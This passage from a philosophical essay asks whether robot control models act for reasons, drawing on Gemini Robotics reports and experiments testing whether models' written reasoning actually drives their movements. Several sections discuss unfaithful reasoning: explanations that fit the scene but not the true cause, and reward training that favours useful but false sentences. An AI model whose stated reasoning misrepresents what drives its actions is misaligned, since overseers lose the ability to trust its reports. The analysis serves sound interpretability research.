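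Google DeepMind's report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a similar method that uses two models together. If someone asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, a reasoning model can look up the weather forecast and issue an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". An action model breaks this into shorter steps and moves the arms. With its "thinking" setting on, the action model also writes short notes before it moves. In one example, it writes that the next step is to put a yellow tennis ball in a white bag, then describes how the left arm and hand will move.

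The team reports that turning this setting on led to a "sizable improvement" in progress on tasks with several steps. The team thinks it is easier for the model to turn an instruction into simple descriptions of movements, and then turn those into movements, than to go directly from instruction to movements. The team also recommends the notes as a way to predict what the robot will do next, but a note can predict a movement accurately without giving the reason for it. Still, the notes place a movement of the arm within a larger step, which is the kind of connection we look for when we ask Anscombe's question "Why?"

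Two newer versions of Gemini Robotics appeared in 2026. Parada introduced the first in July, claiming in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) that it lets robots "reason through every movement". In November, Parada announced the second in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Both keep the division between a reasoning model and an action model. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), humanoid robots using version 2.5 sorted car parts into trays at two Mercedes-Benz plants with a 96% success rate. The reasoning model followed the workflow while the action model controlled the arms and hands.

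Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics 2.5* claims that the robot "can explain its approach while performing an action". The robot uses both a reasoning model and an action model, so it matters which one the explanation is about. The reasoning model may be well placed to explain why the robot is fetching a bracket, because it issued that instruction. But it may have no information about why the action model approached the bracket from the left, just as a restaurant manager may know why a waiter is clearing a table but not why he picked up the glasses first.

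Some movements may come from neither model's plan. IT之家's *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型* reports that version 2.5 has a guidance mechanism that steers the robot away from physical hazards, and compares it to the safety filters that check a chatbot's replies. The mechanism increased safe task completion by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. If the mechanism made an arm swerve around someone's hand, an explanation based only on the plan would leave out the cause.

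### Taking the words away

Verbal reasoning improves a robot's performance, but perhaps not because the robot acts on what it writes. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested three other explanations in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*. Learning to write the text might teach a network to pick out useful information, such as where the objects are. The text might also make training easier by giving the network simpler steps to learn first. Or the extra tokens might help, whatever they contain, by letting the network do more computation.

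To separate these possibilities, the researchers trained robots in several ways. One group learned to write reasoning before moving, but some of its training examples left the reasoning out. These robots wrote nothing at run time, yet on LIBERO-90, a set of tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, they succeeded about 90% of the time, roughly as often as robots that wrote out their reasoning before each movement. Robots that first learned only to write the reasoning, and then learned only to move, did 5.4 percentage points better than robots with no such training. Giving robots the reasoning to read during training, without teaching them to produce it, helped less, and adding empty tokens didn't help.

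On LIBERO-90, most of the benefit seems to have come from learning to write the reasoning, and little from writing it at run time. In tests on a physical robot, controllers that wrote out their reasoning still performed best. Controllers that had trained on reasoning but did not write it out were about three times faster, and they did better than controllers that had never trained on it. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to produce the text gives a network better internal representations, and that reading the text while acting helps it use them.

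A robot that can't state a reason may still act on one. Consider a driving instructor who has a learner call out every hazard. After passing her test, the learner drives in silence, but she still brakes for a child near the road, and for the same reason as when she called hazards out. A network that has learned to write where the mug is might likewise keep registering the mug's position after it stops writing, and push because of it. Better performance alone doesn't show this, since the training could have improved the network's vision in general without making it act on the considerations in the text. To test it, one would have to find the state that represents the mug's position, alter it, and see whether the push changes.

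The result also doesn't show that the sentences have no effect on what the robot does when it writes them. Someone who knows the way may still follow a map, although she would have arrived without it. One could test whether she is following it by giving her a map with a mistake and seeing whether she goes wrong.

### Changing the words

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with DeepThinkVLA, a vision-language-action model that writes its reasoning as ordinary text. The researchers corrupted the robot's instruction, which made it fail much more often. They then gave it the same corrupted instruction but replaced its reasoning with the text it had written in response to the correct instruction. Its success rate recovered by 47.8 percentage points. Corrupting the reasoning did the most harm in tasks where the robot could learn its goal only from language.

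So the text can affect how the arm moves, but it may do so as a second instruction. The replacement text came from a run with the correct instruction and presumably contained the same command. If a waiter is handed a note that reads "take the green cup to table four", the note explains where he goes, but it doesn't describe what he sees in favour of going there. An experiment on reasons would have to change a statement that supports the action and leave the command unchanged.

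*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) comes closer to this. In one example, DeepThinkVLA wrote that its gripper was holding some cream cheese when it wasn't, and that the next step was to put the cheese in a bowl. The researchers corrected both the false statement and the planned step, but the robot's movements hardly changed. They propose judging reasoning by its "actionability", meaning whether correcting the text changes the movement in the intended direction, which a robot could fail even if its text were always accurate.

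These two results are compatible. When the text is the only source of information about the goal, the robot has to rely on it. But the camera also shows whether the gripper is holding anything, so there the robot may respond to the image and ignore the text. If this is right, the model's sentences about what to do are more likely to guide it than its sentences about the scene, which are the ones that would usually give a reason. One example is not enough to establish this, and the correction in that example also changed the intended step. But this explanation would fit the earlier finding that many models do the same thing in a familiar scene whatever the instruction.

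*When Reasoning Helps Action* also introduces a value model that takes the camera image and a half-written piece of reasoning and predicts whether the finished reasoning will be correct. These values help select sentences rather than movements. If those sentences had no effect on the arm, the values wouldn't encode the robot's reasons for moving either.

Training can strengthen the connection between text and movement. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) reports a test that changed how robots' commands took effect. The success rate of a robot that had learned its reasoning only by imitation fell by 32.0 percentage points, almost the same as the 31.6 points for a robot without reasoning. The researchers therefore added reinforcement learning, which rewards the text and the movements together when the task succeeds. They argue that the text helps only if it is causally linked to success in this way.

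However, rewarding success favours useful sentences, even if they are false. Suppose an arm moves more carefully after writing "the mug is full", and careful movements succeed more often. Training would then encourage it to write this about empty mugs too. The sentence would help cause the careful movement, and one could even say that the robot moved carefully because it took the mug to be full. But if training had taught the robot to write the sentence in front of every mug, the sentence would be closer to a helpful superstition than to a conclusion about this mug.

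### Causing a movement and describing its cause

Engineers often call a robot's reasoning faithful when it matches what the robot does. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines the "faithfulness gap" as the mismatch between a written plan and the physical outcome of the robot's actions. Measuring this gap is useful, but it doesn't show whether the plan gives the reason the robot acted on. A robot could write "push the mug inward" and then do so for an unrelated reason, or it could be guided by that plan and fail because it slipped.

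Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, give a stricter definition. They call reasoning functional if it improves performance, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the system selected its action. In their self-driving examples, a car might describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, choose a command such as "turn right" from a list, and then plan its path. The reasoning is faithful only if each step leads to the next. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car must turn right, whatever the camera image shows.

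Taken literally, the formula is too strict, because it makes the path depend only on the chosen manoeuvre, so the car couldn't use the camera to see where the bend begins. A waiter who slides a mug inward because it might fall also uses his eyes to guide his hand, and the risk of a fall is still his reason. It would be enough for the written justification to affect which action the system takes, even if it doesn't determine every detail.

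Such interventions are hard to use in training, so Foutter and colleagues measure something easier. Their program, Pinocchio, checks whether the description fits the scene, whether the justification fits the description, whether the manoeuvre fits the justification, and whether the path fits both. They prove that reasoning that is faithful in their sense would pass all these checks, given a perfect judge, but they acknowledge that reasoning can also pass without being faithful. For example, the mug robot that pushes whatever stands on a dark surface could generate the explanation "the mug is near the edge, so it might fall, so I should push it inward". Every step would fit the scene and the push, but the explanation would be wrong because the robot was responding to the dark surface.

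They also found that better driving doesn't require better explanations. In 200 cases, a person compared a driving model's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The training often brought the car's path closer to an expert driver's even when the model's reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

In another test, Foutter and colleagues edited the camera image. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the car changes lanes and gives the tree as its reason. If the tree is then removed from the image, a car that changed lanes because of the tree should stay in its lane. They found that training with Pinocchio made a car 1.6 times as responsive to rare scenes of this kind as a leading model.

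Foutter and colleagues present this as a direct test of faithfulness, but it can't show that the car acted on its written reasoning. The image might affect the path directly and produce the text as a by-product, in which case removing the tree would change both the path and the text. To show that the text affects the path, researchers would have to change the text while keeping the image the same.

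For the question of reasons, though, the image test may matter more. When someone asks the waiter why he moved the mug, his answer comes too late to have caused the movement, but it is still true if he moved the mug because it might have fallen. A robot's sentence could likewise give its reason correctly without influencing the arm, but the consideration it describes must have influenced the arm. Conversely, the replaced text in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* influenced the arm without necessarily describing any consideration.

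Researchers can also edit images to test how specific the explanation should be. If they replace the tree with a boulder and the car still changes lanes, it was responding to the blocked lane rather than to the tree in particular. Engineers could similarly show the mug robot a plate near the edge, or a mug near the edge of a table with a raised rim that would stop it from falling. If the robot still pushes the mug away from the rim, "because it might fall" is probably the wrong explanation, even if "because it was near the edge" is right. But passing such a test is not enough to show that a system acts for a reason, since a smoke detector would pass a similar test for responding to smoke.

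### The dispute over machine reasons

The field of explainable AI develops methods for explaining the outputs of systems whose inner workings are hard to follow. Some philosophers think these explanations can give a system's reasons, but Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that they cannot do so on either of the two main kinds of theory about motivating reasons.

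On causal or dispositional theories, an agent's reasons depend on what causes its actions or what it is disposed to do. Graff objects that motivating reasons also involve the normative attitude of taking something to count in favour of what one does. He thinks it is unclear how the causal states of such a system could amount to this attitude.

According to interpretative theories, an explanation in terms of reasons shows a decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must then be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision seemed worth making. The decision-maker must also have beliefs and concerns that we can recognise. Graff holds that neither the systems nor the methods for explaining them meet these conditions. He recommends causal explanations instead, because people who hear about a system's "reasons" may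 expect too much of it and rely on it too heavily.

His objection to the causal theories applies well to a silent value-based controller. The value of 0.81 causes the push, and engineers can report this, but nothing in the controller treats the mug's position as favouring the push. At most, the controller ranks the push above a direct grasp. It is much like Quinn's man with the brute disposition to turn on radios.

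It is harder to deny that a controller acts for reasons when it states its reasoning before it moves. A robot arm might write "the mug is near the edge, so I should push it inward" and then push the mug. If engineers changed the first half to "the mug is in the middle of the table" and let the robot complete the sentence, it might write that it should grasp the mug directly, and then do so. If they changed the first half to "the mug is blue", it might still push. Such a robot would have a state that represents a consideration, and this would cause a second state that represents what the consideration supports, which would in turn cause the arm to move. This suggests a possible answer to Graff's question of how causal states could ground a normative attitude. He could reply that the robot learned to continue "near the edge, so" with "push" because its training text did, and that continuing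 a sentence is different from understanding why its first half supports its second. But people also learn what supports what through training, so he would need to say what else the robot lacks.

On interpretative theories, the robot may lack the relevant concerns. If the waiter is asked why it matters that the mug might have fallen, he can say that he would have to sweep up the pieces. The talking robot can give the same answer, but it would be inaccurate if the robot never sweeps and nothing in its behaviour depends on whether anyone has to. Engineers could test for a more modest concern, such as avoiding breakages, by checking whether the robot treats a glass mug differently from a plastic one and accepts a slower grasp to protect the glass. If it did so across many tasks, we could recognise this as a concern, at least in its behaviour. Whether this is enough depends on whether a concern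 also requires that something matter to the robot, which no experiment with text or images can settle.

Graff's doctoral thesis, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), also argues that current and foreseeable AI systems have no moral reasons. Following Wittgenstein, he holds that having such reasons depends on sharing a form of life, roughly the activities and reactions that give human words and practices their point, and that these systems don't share ours. This argument doesn't obviously extend to the mug example. A dog shares only a little of our form of life, and we may still think it digs because there is a bone under the soil.

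The thesis also develops a formal model of moral reasoning, "numeric default logic", which shows that Graff's doubts are not about the use of numbers. In this model, a reason is the premise of a rule that other considerations can override. Both the propositions and the rules have numerical values, so the model can combine reasons for and against an action. Graff sketches how a machine could learn the rules' values by the method used to train neural networks. In a version for the mug robot, "the mug is near the edge" might support pushing with a strength of 0.8, and "the table is wet" might oppose it with a strength of 0.5. Each of these numbers belongs to a link between a proposition and an action, whereas the stored action value of 0.81 belongs only to the push.

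### Working well and answering for what one does

In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs through the system's own practical reasons and reasoning. Their first premise is that people rely on AI systems because of how well these systems perform. One way to reach their conclusion from this premise is to add that a system could hardly work well in varied situations unless it responded to the considerations that matter for the task. An explanation that mentions those considerations would then tell us more than a list of calculations. For example, learning that a robot arm pushed a mug because the mug was near the edge would be more helpful than learning the activations in the controller's last layer.

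This version of the argument supports explanations that cite what a system responds to, but it doesn't show that these are the system's reasons. As with Butterfill's flowers, the facts that make the silent robot's pushes useful could justify them without being the reasons it acted on. A defender could answer that, in one sense of "reason", responding to the right considerations is enough. In that sense, the silent robot and the talking one both have reasons, and it seems the smoke detector does too.

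In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) argues, following the philosopher Robert Brandom, that an AI system can belong to the "space of reasons", the domain in which we justify claims and hold one another to them, if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons. The complexity of its network doesn't disqualify it. In Brandom's theory of meaning, inferentialism, a claim's meaning depends on what supports it, what follows from it and what it rules out. A player who says that the mug might fall should therefore accept that the mug is not fixed to the table, and should withdraw or defend the claim if someone points out that the mug is fixed.

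A controller needs language to play this game. The robots in these experiments that have it could play, but they mostly write a few lines and move, and nobody challenges them. One could test such a robot by telling it, as it prepares to push a mug, that someone has glued the mug to the table. If the robot agreed and then pushed anyway, it would be like one whose corrected reasoning leaves its movements unchanged. If it dropped the plan and looked for another mug, its reply and its movement would both depend on the same information.

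Marchettoni's condition concerns a system's general abilities, so meeting it isn't enough to show why the robot made a particular push. People who are very good at giving reasons sometimes give the wrong ones for what they have just done. Similarly, a robot that could defend its push against every challenge might still have pushed because the table was dark. To find out, one would have to test it with a lighter table.
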